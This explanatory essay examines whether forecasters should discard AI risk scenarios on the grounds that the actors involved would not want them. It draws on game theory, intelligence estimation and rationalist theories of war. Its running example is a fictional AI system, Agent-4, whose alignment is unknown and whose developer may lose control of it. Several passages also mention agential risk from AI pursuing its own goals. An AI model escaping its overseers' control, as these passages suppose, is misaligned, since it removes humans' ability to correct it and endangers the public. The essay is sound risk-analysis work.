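# Filtering AI risk scenarios by what the actors would want

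## What it means to filter scenarios by incentives

Forecasters and policy analysts who study the risks of advanced AI often work with scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how events might unfold over the coming years. They can imagine far more scenarios than they can examine, so they need a way to choose which to set aside. A common method is to consider what each person, company and government in a scenario stands to gain, and to drop the scenario if any of them would have to act against their own interests.

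*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI forecasts, includes a scenario that can be filtered this way. In 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using its newest system, Agent-4, to speed up its own AI research fiftyfold. OpenBrain does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning whether it has the goals its makers intended. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting the system down would cripple its research and give DeepCent the lead. Suppose OpenBrain carries on and loses control. A sceptical reader might object that nobody would want this outcome. The company's owners and its government would lose as much as anyone, so surely somebody would have stopped it.

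This objection applies an incentive filter, which means it rejects or downgrades a scenario because some actor in it would have to act against its own interests. An actor is any person, group, company, state or AI system whose choices the scenario depends on. A hard filter deletes the scenario, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and under the ordinary rules of probability no later evidence can raise a zero. A soft filter lowers the probability but keeps it above zero. For example, an analyst who gave the OpenBrain story a 10% chance before thinking about motives, and 2% afterwards, has applied a soft filter. But if the analyst then leaves the story out of a minister's briefing because 2% seems too small to mention, the minister gets the same briefing a hard filter would have produced.

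The choice between the two matters most for tail events, which are unlikely but have large consequences. Lowering a scenario's probability from 2% to zero hardly changes a forecast of what will most likely happen, but if the scenario ends in catastrophe, it can remove most of the expected harm from the analysis.

Analysts cannot observe an actor's interests directly, so every version of the filter relies on apparent interest, which is what an outsider thinks would serve the actor. This may differ from what the actor wants or believes. One frequent error, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, is to assume that another actor sees and weighs things as the analyst does. Base rates and residual categories give some protection against overconfidence about motives. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened among all the cases in which it could have. A residual category is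 the share of probability that a forecaster keeps for routes to an outcome that nobody has listed.

### Where analysts use the test

Business planners made the filter a routine check. *Scenario Planning*, a 1995 paper by the management scholar Paul Schoemaker in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, sets out a procedure for building scenarios that includes a consistency check on stakeholders, the parties with something to gain or lose. If a draft scenario leaves a major stakeholder in a position that it dislikes and has the power to change, the scenario will not stay as written, and the planners should work out what it would turn into. The check is more a reason to revise a scenario than to discard it. Asking for reasons can also backfire, because Schoemaker had found in earlier research that people who have to give reasons for an extreme outcome may end up with a narrower range of expectations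 than before if they do not believe their own reasons. Someone who tries to imagine why a company would risk disaster, and thinks only of silly motives, may become even more certain that no company would.

By then, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell had made the best-known successful use of the filter. Pierre Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, described how the planning team he led in the early 1970s studied oil producers one at a time. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so the team expected Iran to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Wack attributed this to national interest: "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income from pumping at full capacity. The planners found that no major exporter had both ample reserves and ample ability to absorb the revenue, so none had a strong motive to keep raising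 output to suit its customers.

This analysis undermined an optimistic scenario that the team called "three-miracles". It needed huge oil finds in every promising province at once, and Shell's exploration staff gave each province only a 30% chance. Even with only three provinces, the chance of all three succeeding would be below 3% if the finds were independent. The scenario also needed years without a war, accident or surge in demand, because the world would have no spare capacity. Finally, it needed producers to deplete their reserves to suit consumers and save the proceeds while inflation eroded their value. Wack thought this third miracle projected the values of consuming countries onto producers, an error also called mirror-imaging. The team dropped the scenario in 1973, and the oil shock came that autumn.

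The episode is good evidence that the filter can work when analysts reason from each actor's actual circumstances, although Wack was describing his own team's work twelve years later, and the team had tentatively dated the disruption to 1975. Shell's planners also applied the filter less strictly than the word "miracle" suggests. They kept a muddle-through scenario that they could not rationally justify, as a check on strategy. They later added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

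Security officials apply similar reasoning to attackers. A traditional formula rates a threat by the adversary's intent, capability and opportunity. British officials replace opportunity with the vulnerability of targets when they assess threats for the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's internal assessment of national risks. The latest edition is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026). Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials combine the three factors into the percentage chance that a malicious event, such as a terrorist or cyber attack, happens at least once in two years. For severe weather or accidents, they leave out intent and use a five-year period. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says the period is shorter for attacks because malicious threats can change much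 more quickly.

Officials score malicious and non-malicious risks on the same five-point scale, which runs from under 0.2% to over 25%. The lowest band excludes zero, so weak intent can lower an attack's score without removing it from the scale. To that extent, the method is a soft filter. But before scoring a risk, officials define its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and they could drop an attack at this stage if they think nobody would mount it. They assess accidents on a separate track, so an event can be included even if nobody intends it. For example, the 2026 guide lists nuclear miscalculation, which no government would intend, among the country's most significant risks.

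The filter is harder to see in AI scenario work because it is part of a calculation. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, reviewed several such exercises. In the largest, Kilian and colleagues described the future by 14 features, including the intensity of the race between developers, the region in the lead and how far companies coordinate on safety standards. The features had 47 possible values in total, enough for 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers surveyed experts on each feature, then used a computational technique called General Morphological Analysis to group the answers into four scenarios. Reducing fifteen million combinations to four scenarios required assuming that some combinations are plausible and others are not. Those assumptions can include unstated judgements about motive. If the experts believe that fierce rivals never cooperate on safety,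 the analysis will probably exclude a future with both a fierce race and close cooperation, even though no one has argued against it. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them, and that AI experts disagree widely and change their answers with the wording of the question.

Hua and Belfield faced a smaller version of the problem when they studied how well European competition law would hold up under different paths of AI development. Their five features allowed 486 combinations. They mostly assessed the law against one feature at a time, so they did not have to declare any combination implausible. But this approach could miss effects that appear only when features occur together, and such effects are common in the behaviour of rivals.

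### Wanting an outcome and wanting a step

"Nobody would want that" can mean that nobody would want a scenario's outcome, or that the actors would not want to take the steps that lead to it. For a lone actor with good foresight, the two claims tend to agree, because people don't usually take steps they expect to lead to an outcome they don't want. With two actors, each can want to take every one of its steps even though neither wants the outcome.

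For example, two AI laboratories might each have to decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause work on a risky system or race ahead. The table scores how well each outcome suits each laboratory. Laboratory A's score comes first, and higher scores are better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. So both race and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

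Filtering this game by outcome rules out the race, because each laboratory likes it less than the joint pause, while filtering by step rules out the joint pause, because each laboratory gains a point by breaking it. Analysts can describe both filters in the same words, but in this game filtering by step gives the better forecast. The AI Futures Project's own test is whether every actor has already made its best move given everyone else's. It applies the filter mainly to hopeful scenarios like the joint pause, such as an international AI agreement whose author has forgotten that the signatories will probably look for ways out.

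Small changes to the scores can reverse the result. Suppose an inspector can detect racing and fine the offender. Any fine above one point makes pausing the best reply in both cases, because racing then scores less than the 3 points for pausing when the rival pauses, and less than the 0 points for pausing when the rival races. Apart from the fine, the laboratories' preferences are unchanged. But the fine works only if someone can see who is racing. The AI Futures Project faced this problem while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause. Much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist, so the writers added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story.

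Now suppose there is no fine, but racing alone is worth only 2 because an unsafe system endangers the laboratory that builds it. Pausing becomes the best reply to a pause, while racing is still the best reply to racing, so each laboratory's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to A on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A therefore does better by pausing only when p is above one half. Two laboratories that would both prefer a joint pause can therefore end up racing out of mistrust, and an analyst who knew their preferences perfectly would still not know whether they would pause or race.

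Unlike the laboratories in this example, real ones choose repeatedly and can talk to each other, and the threat of future retaliation can sustain a pause that would fail if they chose only once. Analysts don't have a table of real laboratories' scores, but they can use simulated interaction, a forecasting method in which people play the parties to a conflict and their joint decision serves as the forecast. The score of 1 for a mutual race may also be an average of very different results, some fine and some disastrous. OpenBrain's managers can choose to keep Agent-4 running without wanting to lose control of it, just as a driver can choose to overtake on a bend without wanting a crash.

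### How an unwanted event still happens

The race is one of at least five ways an event can happen even though no one, or almost no one, wants it.

- In a collective trap, each actor takes the step that suits it best given what the others are doing, and the steps add up to a result they all dislike.
- An actor with false beliefs aims at one outcome and gets another, sometimes through misplaced certainty, which is false confidence that it knows how its action will turn out.
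- Some actors have unusual aims: they value things that the analyst would not think of wanting, or they show risk acceptance, a willingness to take a gamble that a cautious actor with the same goals would refuse.
- Internal politics can commit a company or a state to a course that serves a leader, a faction or a department at the expense of the whole.
- An accident needs no decision in favour of the event, only a fault or a slip in something that people were running for another purpose.

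In a scheme that Convergence Analysis reports, Kilian and colleagues divide AI risks differently, into misuse, structural risks, accidents and agential risks. Misuse mostly involves unusual aims, and structural risks include the collective trap. Agential risks come from AI systems that pursue their own goals. The original objection, "nobody would want that", is ambiguous here, because people who raise it have usually considered only what humans want. The scheme has no category for false beliefs or internal politics, perhaps because they can contribute to any of the four.

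A forecaster who keeps an event that the actors would not want should be able to explain how it could still happen. The AI Futures Project accepts that actors can fail to do what is best for them because of coordination failures, ignorance or options they never considered, but it asks anyone who relies on such a failure to state the reason. Reasons are easy to find for OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind, which may make stopping feel impossible. The managers may wrongly believe that Agent-4 is aligned, and the chief executive may want something that the board does not know about. A critic who wants to rule out the scenario has to answer all of these, because rebutting one may not weaken the others.

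## The case for trusting incentives

People who trust incentives place the burden of proof on whoever expects an actor to go against its interests, because forecasters could never drop a scenario if the mere possibility of a mistake were enough to keep it. They accept that companies and governments blunder, but they think outsiders can often learn what an actor wants and can rarely predict which blunder it will make.

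The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay puts this attitude into practice with the question "Is the world in equilibrium?", which tests whether every actor has already made its best move. Suppose a writer has the United States and China sign an agreement to limit AI development and then keep it for two years. The writer should stop at the signing and ask what either country could gain by cheating, perhaps with a hidden data centre. If cheating is worth the risk, the writer has to add something that makes it unattractive or let the agreement fail, and then repeat the question for the new version.

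The group also runs tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments. It values them partly because players pursue the aims of their assigned roles, so the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium. The group recognizes that an actor's aims may not be obvious, and one of the "what if" questions it suggests is whether a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator. Its rules let writers have actors make mistakes, but writers must give a reason for each mistake so that critics can examine it. For example, a critic can assess the claim that a president will ignore a warning because the last three were false much more easily than the claim that presidents make mistakes.

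### Kent's four conditions

Intelligence analysts had long before tried to work out when outsiders can rely on this kind of reasoning. Sherman Kent ran the board that drafted the main forecasts of the US intelligence agencies, and he wrote *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) after the board had wrongly judged that Soviet missiles were unlikely to appear in Cuba. Kent still defended the method. In hundreds of cases, he wrote, formal estimates had correctly predicted what a foreign leader would do, and behind those predictions lay four assumptions:

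- The leader is of sound mind.
- The leader cannot decide alone and on a whim. Advisers will at least discuss the decision, and outside dictatorships it also has to survive scrutiny by the government and the public.
- The leader knows the country's traditions, its broad interests and the policies meant to protect them.
- The leader is well informed, and has read and thought about what diplomats and intelligence officers report.

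Together these narrow a leader's choices so much that a well-prepared analyst can be fairly confident about what remains. Kent thought that when these constraints fail, the analyst will probably be wrong every time, because no method can predict when an opponent is about to make a dramatic mistake.

Kent also thought the alternatives were worse. An analyst who only lists things the other side might do doesn't help someone who has to prepare. One who assumes the other side will do every harmful thing it can, even when that would damage its own aims, will never be surprised, but readers will either stop listening or panic and adopt a drastically wrong policy. AI forecasters who refuse to filter out any catastrophe face the same problem.

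The interests also have to be those of the people who will decide. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, including some former Communists. Its members soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, to which Stalin or Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day".

Kent had governments in mind, and his conditions fit some AI actors better than others. The chief executive of an AI company will normally meet the first. The second holds in part, since large decisions need money, staff and computing power that other people control, although a founder with enough votes can overrule a board. The third has to be adapted, because a company's equivalent of the national interest is its survival, revenue and position against rivals, and a young industry has few settled traditions about risk. The fourth fits least well. Kent distinguished between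 facts that somebody knows and matters that nobody yet knows. An executive can be well informed about customers and competitors and still be unable to find out whether a new system has the goals its makers intended. For example, OpenBrain's managers could read every report on Agent-4 and still not know whether it had those goals.

A head of state has ministries, intelligence services and a long record of national policy, so the third and fourth conditions are usually better met than for an executive, except on the same technical question about AI. The second depends on the constitution and the circumstances, because leaders tend to consult fewer people in a crisis. A small group, such as a terrorist cell or a sect, may satisfy only the first. Its members can debate a plan, but mostly with people who joined because they already agreed, and they don't answer to a public or a legislature. An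 analyst who dismisses an attack by such a group because "nobody would gain from it" is applying Kent's reasoning where most of its conditions aren't met.

### How war can be a reasoned choice

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed how two governments that reason well and weigh the losses can still end up at war. The fact that governments keep fighting wars that hurt both sides is therefore weaker evidence against trusting incentives than it looks.

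Fearon's example has two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both would gain from any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and war would cost A *a* and B *b*, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. That range exists as long as war costs something. The result assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither leader likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon thought few leaders did, with Hitler a possible exception.

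So an analyst who points out that a government expects to gain from a war also has to explain why it could not gain more from a deal. Fearon found two convincing explanations.

The first is private information that a state has reason to misrepresent. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but a state that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rival has a reason not to believe it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not change the Russians' minds by talking, because they would have had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and explaining how it planned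 to win would have made winning harder. In July 1914, German leaders discounted Russian warnings because Russia, too, had a reason to exaggerate. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it. A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how this can cause a preventive war. Suppose two states divide $100 in each of two years, and a war in the first year would settle both divisions. One state is declining, with a 70% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to it. If it waits, war next year will be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = $0, so its rival will have no need to offer it anything then. The most it can get by waiting is this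 year's $100, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state $130 over the two years and its rival $70. But the rival would have to hand over $30 of that in the second year, when it is the stronger side, and it has no way to commit itself to doing so.

A large advantage from striking first can have a similar effect. If a surprise attack raised either side's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, attacking first would be worth $60 to each, and no peaceful split of $100 gives both sides $60. Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought such advantages mostly make other causes more dangerous by shrinking the range of workable deals. He also considered prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but found them less convincing because states can usually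 compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are also commitment problems.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to AI and puts more weight on commitment. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state about to gain a decisive lead is like the rising rival in the example, because it may sincerely promise to share the benefits and still be unable to make the promise binding. An analyst therefore can't rule out an attack on a rival's data centres just because war would hurt both countries. It is more useful to ask how fast the balance of power is shifting and whether the leading state could bind itself to its promises.

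Fearon did not claim that governments always reason this well. If private information about military strength were a common cause of war, he argued, diplomatic records should show leaders becoming less confident of victory when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear instance. He suggested that the limits of leaders' reasoning might explain disagreements about strength better than private information does. He also left out cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such cases very important in practice.

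### Whether states usually reason well

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato make a bolder claim in their book *How States Think*. In an extract published by UnHerd as *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (2023), they write that "most states are rational most of the time". They call a state rational if its leaders rely on credible theories of how international politics works and reach decisions through open and vigorous debate. A credible theory is logical, rests on realistic assumptions and has substantial evidence behind it. The definition doesn't require morality or success, since a well-reasoned policy can fail for reasons nobody could foresee.

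In "Thinking Like a State" (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, they defended the claim against another political scientist, Keren Yarhi-Milo. They had examined ten decisions often cited as irrational, including Germany's in July 1914 and Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, and judged all ten rational. They judged four others irrational, including Britain's failure to stand up to Germany in 1938 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

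Choosing notorious cases makes sense to show that a disaster need not come from bad thinking, but the fourteen cases cannot show how often states think well, because they are not a random sample of state decisions. Mearsheimer and Rosato also argue that if irrationality were the norm, no one could understand or predict what states do. That would be a reason to hope that states are rational, but it is not evidence that they are.

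Even if the claim is true, it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. Mearsheimer and Rosato accept several theories as credible, some based on the balance of power and others on the benefits of trade, democracy and international institutions. Different theories can lead to opposite policies. A forecaster who knows that a government is rational in this sense still has to find out which theory its leaders believe.

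Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at the Washington research institute CSIS, argued in *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a gamble with reasonable odds, given what Russia believed at the time. Writing after the invasion had begun to fail, he listed five assumptions behind it that turned out to be false but had solid evidence in their favour beforehand. Polls suggested that Ukraine was divided, and 40% of its people said they would not defend the country. President Zelensky had an approval rating of around 31% and no experience of war. The Russian army had been through major reforms since 2008 and had taken Crimea quickly in 2014. Ukraine's equipment was mostly old, and recent American efforts to arm and train forces in Syria and Afghanistan had gone badly.

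Cancian wanted to improve forecasting. He thought that calling Putin deluded gave analysts an excuse, since nobody can blame them for failing to predict madness. If he is right, the analysts who thought Russia would lose too much by invading misjudged what its leaders believed, and the same kind of reasoning would have produced a better forecast if they had understood those beliefs better.

### A model built on what the players want

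Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has gone further than most in turning this reasoning into a procedure. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) describes his original forecasting model and a successor. The original model uses three numbers for each player on an issue, usually from interviews with experts. Position is what the player is currently asking for, on a line between the two extremes. Influence is how far the player could sway the others if everyone tried their hardest. Salience is how much priority the player gives the issue.

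Suppose the issue is how long companies must wait before releasing a new AI model, where 0 means no wait and 100 means a year.

| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 60 | 90 | 5,400 |
| Regulator | 70 | 80 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Legislature | 90 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

Weighting the positions by influence alone gives an average of about 63. Weighting them by salience as well lowers it to 45, because the company cares a lot about the issue and the legislature is busy with other things.

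The model then goes through the players in pairs. For instance, the company decides whether to challenge the regulator. The model uses the regulator's salience as the probability that it will resist, here 50%. If the regulator gives way, the company wins. If it resists, the outcome depends on the relative power of the two sides, including the support each expects from others. If the company would win such a fight 40% of the time, and winning is scored as 1 and losing as 0, a challenge is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The company compares this with the value of leaving things alone, which depends on whether the current policy is likely to last and, if it doesn't, which way the regulator would drift. If leaving things alone is worth 0.5, the company issues the challenge.

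The model makes the same calculation from each player's side in every pair, and also estimates how each player thinks its rival sees the contest. The newer version adds a fourth number for how much a player prefers reaching an agreement to holding its ground. It also lets players revise their beliefs about whether a rival would fight or compromise. Players bargain in rounds until another round would leave the average player worse off.

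Stanley Feder, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), measured the original model's best-known results. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying that the agency had tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known, and found it accurate 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita counts more than 1,700 cases across such evaluations, but concedes that most of the evaluations lack an explanation of how accuracy was measured. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the government experts who supplied the model's numbers were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Feder had found the model exactly right in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the experts.

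Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, objected that a 90% success rate means little if the questions are easy, since forecasting no rain in Phoenix would do as well. Bueno de Mesquita quotes this objection in *Judging Judgment* (2010) and answers it with a sample of the questions, such as who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions were not trivial, but the sample cannot show how hard the others were. Tetlock also suspected that the model might do no better than simple averaging.

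Tests on European Union decisions partly support him. In a large comparison, Christopher Achen found that the weighted average of governments' opening positions, the kind of calculation that gave 45 above, did at least as well as any of the more complicated models. Bueno de Mesquita then tried his own models on nine European issues with complete data. The median error was 18.5 points out of 100 for the original model, 12.5 for the weighted average and 7.7 for the newer model. The newer model did well, but on very few cases. For other issues, he lacked data on the players' willingness to compromise and had to give them all the same middling score. When he did this for the nine issues, the newer model's mean error rose from about 9 to about 22, almost twice that of the weighted average. He argues that the European Union is too cooperative to be a fair test of models designed for bargaining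 under threat.

Bueno de Mesquita also gave the newer model data from 1980 and had it forecast how democratic each of about a hundred countries would become. He compared its forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. He reports that assuming no change was more accurate during the 1980s and the model was more accurate after 1990. But he ran this comparison after the period had ended, using a theory of political change he had helped develop in the meantime, so it is weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance.

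On balance, this record supports trusting incentives when someone has measured them. The model starts from what informed people say each player is asking for, not from first principles about what players ought to want, and Achen's result suggests that much of its accuracy comes from that information. An analyst who guesses at a company's motives has skipped that step. The model also forecasts where bargaining will end among outcomes that the players are pushing for. Nobody at OpenBrain is asking to lose control of Agent-4, so a model of this kind would include no player who favors that outcome.

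### What the filter rules out in advance

A choice depends on both aims and beliefs, so an analyst who can adjust both after the event can make almost any choice look sensible. OpenBrain's decision to keep Agent-4 running is an example. Suppose staying ahead is worth 1, shutting down is worth 0, losing control is a loss of *L*, and the managers put the chance of losing control at *q*. Keeping the system running is then worth (1 − *q*) − *qL*, which is positive whenever *q* is below 1/(1 + *L*). If the managers think losing control would be 99 times as bad as staying ahead would be good, they should keep it running only if they put the chance below 1%. If they think it would be only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. An analyst can always find values of *L* and *q* that fit the decision, whether the managers kept the system running or shut it down.

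The position can therefore rule out a scenario only if the analyst sets the probabilities and payoffs beforehand, using evidence other than the choice itself. Suppose the managers have told their board that the chance of a loss is 10% and that the loss would be 99 times the gain. Carrying on then has an expected value of −9, counting the gain as 1, so the analyst can clearly forecast that they will stop. If they carry on anyway, the forecast was wrong and the analyst has learned something about them.

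Mearsheimer and Rosato have trouble meeting this standard. Yarhi-Milo objected that no one could prove their definition wrong, because it does not separate real debate from a show of debate. They counted the invasion of Ukraine as rational partly because Putin had consulted advisers, but the Security Council meeting he held three days earlier was televised, and every member agreed with him. They classed the Iraq war as irrational even though the Bush administration did argue about it, and they maintain that Bush's deputies shut down the discussions that mattered. Readers still have to judge each case separately, and a forecaster could not have made that judgement in advance. *What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck, 2023) makes a related complaint that the book's case studies are too short to rule out other explanations.

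Cancian's list does better, since anyone could have looked up the polls and the state of the two armies in January 2022. But he chose the five assumptions after he knew that Putin had invaded, and by his own account outsiders looking at the same data had expected failure. The list shows that an analyst could have considered an invasion a real possibility, but not that the analyst could have been sure Putin would invade.

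Fearon admitted a similar limit. Secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a deal. Disputes differ in how quickly power is shifting and how much harm a war would do compared with what is at stake. Analysts can estimate both in advance and judge a war more or less likely as a result, but they can rarely rule it out. Followed strictly, the best-developed theory of rational war therefore supports a soft filter.

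A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's essay argued that analysts should not treat a nation as a rational actor until it has consistently behaved like one, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and changing export controls. This stricter test would base the filter on past behavior, but it would also leave forecasters with little to say about a new leader, or about an AI company facing a decision that no company has faced before.

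## The case for expecting error, ideology and internal politics

Forecasters who distrust the incentive filter object that judgements of an actor's apparent interest usually leave out its false beliefs, unfamiliar aims and internal disputes. These can lead a government or company to do something that looks senseless from outside, even though everyone involved could explain their own part in it. This view is useful for forecasting only if an analyst can spot the conditions for such errors before the event.

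### Seeing what one expects

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold. He drew partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and at first they sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Evidence about a foreign government's intentions is far more ambiguous than a playing card, so leaders' expectations can distort their reading of it more.

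Jervis did not think this made leaders irrational, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory and no theory fits every fact. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but in Jervis's view both men fitted each new piece of evidence to what they already believed. So a forecaster can't identify a leader who is about to blunder just by looking for a closed mind. Jervis also doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people suppose. American officials in the 1960s would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they didn't expect it to, so they read ambiguous evidence as a sign that it wouldn't.

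He hypothesises that leaders tend to err in one direction, seeing other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. An analyst who asks what "China" or "the company" wants can make the same mistake by treating a divided organisation as a single actor.

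Forecasters can often find out where a leader's expectations come from. In another experiment Jervis cites, researchers gave the same business case to executives from sales, accounting and production, and asked what would be best for the whole company. The executives' answers heavily reflected their own departments. A chief executive's career is usually public, and so are the past crises a president keeps mentioning in speeches.

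Jervis also thought people find it easier to explain away contrary evidence when it comes bit by bit. OpenBrain's managers might stop Agent-4 after one dramatic failure but keep it running through twenty small anomalies.

Another warning sign is a set of beliefs that fit together too conveniently. In 1939, Finns who thought it would be disastrous to give the Soviet Union a military base also thought the Soviets would back down if Finland refused, while those who thought a concession would do little harm expected the Soviets to fight. How much a concession would hurt has little to do with whether the other side is bluffing, so Jervis suspected that people had adjusted one belief to make the choice easier. A manager who believes both that a pause would ruin the company and that the system is safe may have done the same.

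### Routines and bargains inside organisations

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1969) compared foreign policy to a chess game in which an observer sees the moves on a screen but not who makes them. The moves might come from one player trying to win, as the observer will naturally assume, from a loose alliance of organisations that each follow their own routine, or from several players with different aims who bargain over every move. Allison called the usual assumption of a single purposeful player the rational policy model, and offered the other two possibilities as supplements to it.

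Allison's organizational process model starts from the fact that large organisations rely on rehearsed procedures, so the best forecast of what they will do tomorrow is usually what they are doing today. By the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American naval commander there had received a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. According to Allison, the navy still did exactly what it had done the day before, whereas anyone expecting a purposeful response would have predicted that the fleet would be at sea.

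Routines also limit what leaders can choose. In 1914 the Russian tsar could order full mobilisation or none, because the army had no workable plan for a partial one. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy was interested in a small air strike on the Soviet missiles. The US Air Force classed the missiles as mobile and planned a much larger attack, with as many as 500 sorties, though civilian experts later found that the missiles took six days to move and reassemble. A forecaster can check an organisation's standing plans, budgets and exercises to see which options it has practised. If OpenBrain has never rehearsed shutting down a major system, a shutdown is less likely than a forecaster would expect from its managers' preferences.

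In the bureaucratic politics model, officials bargain with each other and can produce a result that none of them intended. Their jobs often predict their positions. When Congress examined the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, an admiral called it a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it. To judge the risk of an attack, Allison suggested asking whether attacking could solve a personal or departmental problem for any member of the government. This is still reasoning from incentives, but the incentives belong to people instead of countries. An analyst applying the model to OpenBrain would find out who has promised investors a release date and who has the authority to stop the release.

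Outsiders often can't get this information. Allison admitted that accurate accounts of bargaining inside governments are rare even after the event. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded from the internal logic of all three models that they needed "substantial reformulation". Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised version in 1999, but the historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that it failed to explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

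The journalist Michael Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objected that Allison's models leave out chance and minor characters. At the height of the crisis, the northern lights blinded an American U-2 pilot on a flight to the North Pole, and he strayed over the Soviet Union for about ninety minutes. The flight was one of a series of routine air-sampling missions, and neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew they were still going on. Nobody could have forecast this particular accident, but an analyst who had asked which routine flights were continuing near the Soviet border could have seen that an incident was possible. Allison's attention to routine therefore covers part of what Dobbs thought was missing.

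### Rulers who hear only agreement

"The Unpredictable Dictators", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2023), argues that the rational actor model, which assumes that leaders gather information and weigh costs carefully, is especially unreliable for autocrats. All leaders overlook things, but democracies give other people more chances to stop a bad idea. An autocrat may never hear the objections. Only a few top officials appear to have known of Putin's plan to invade Ukraine, and they shared his beliefs about Russia's chances.

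The essay applies this to Taiwan. Most analysts think a Chinese invasion is unlikely soon because China probably lacks the forces to carry one out with acceptable losses. Their forecast assumes that Xi Jinping knows this. But Xi, surrounded by people who agree with him, could persuade himself that the war would be short, that many Taiwanese would welcome his troops and that the United States would stay out.

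A calculating ruler can have reason to choose poor advisers. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) present a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but makes losing power more dangerous, so the ruler puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence in choosing advisers.

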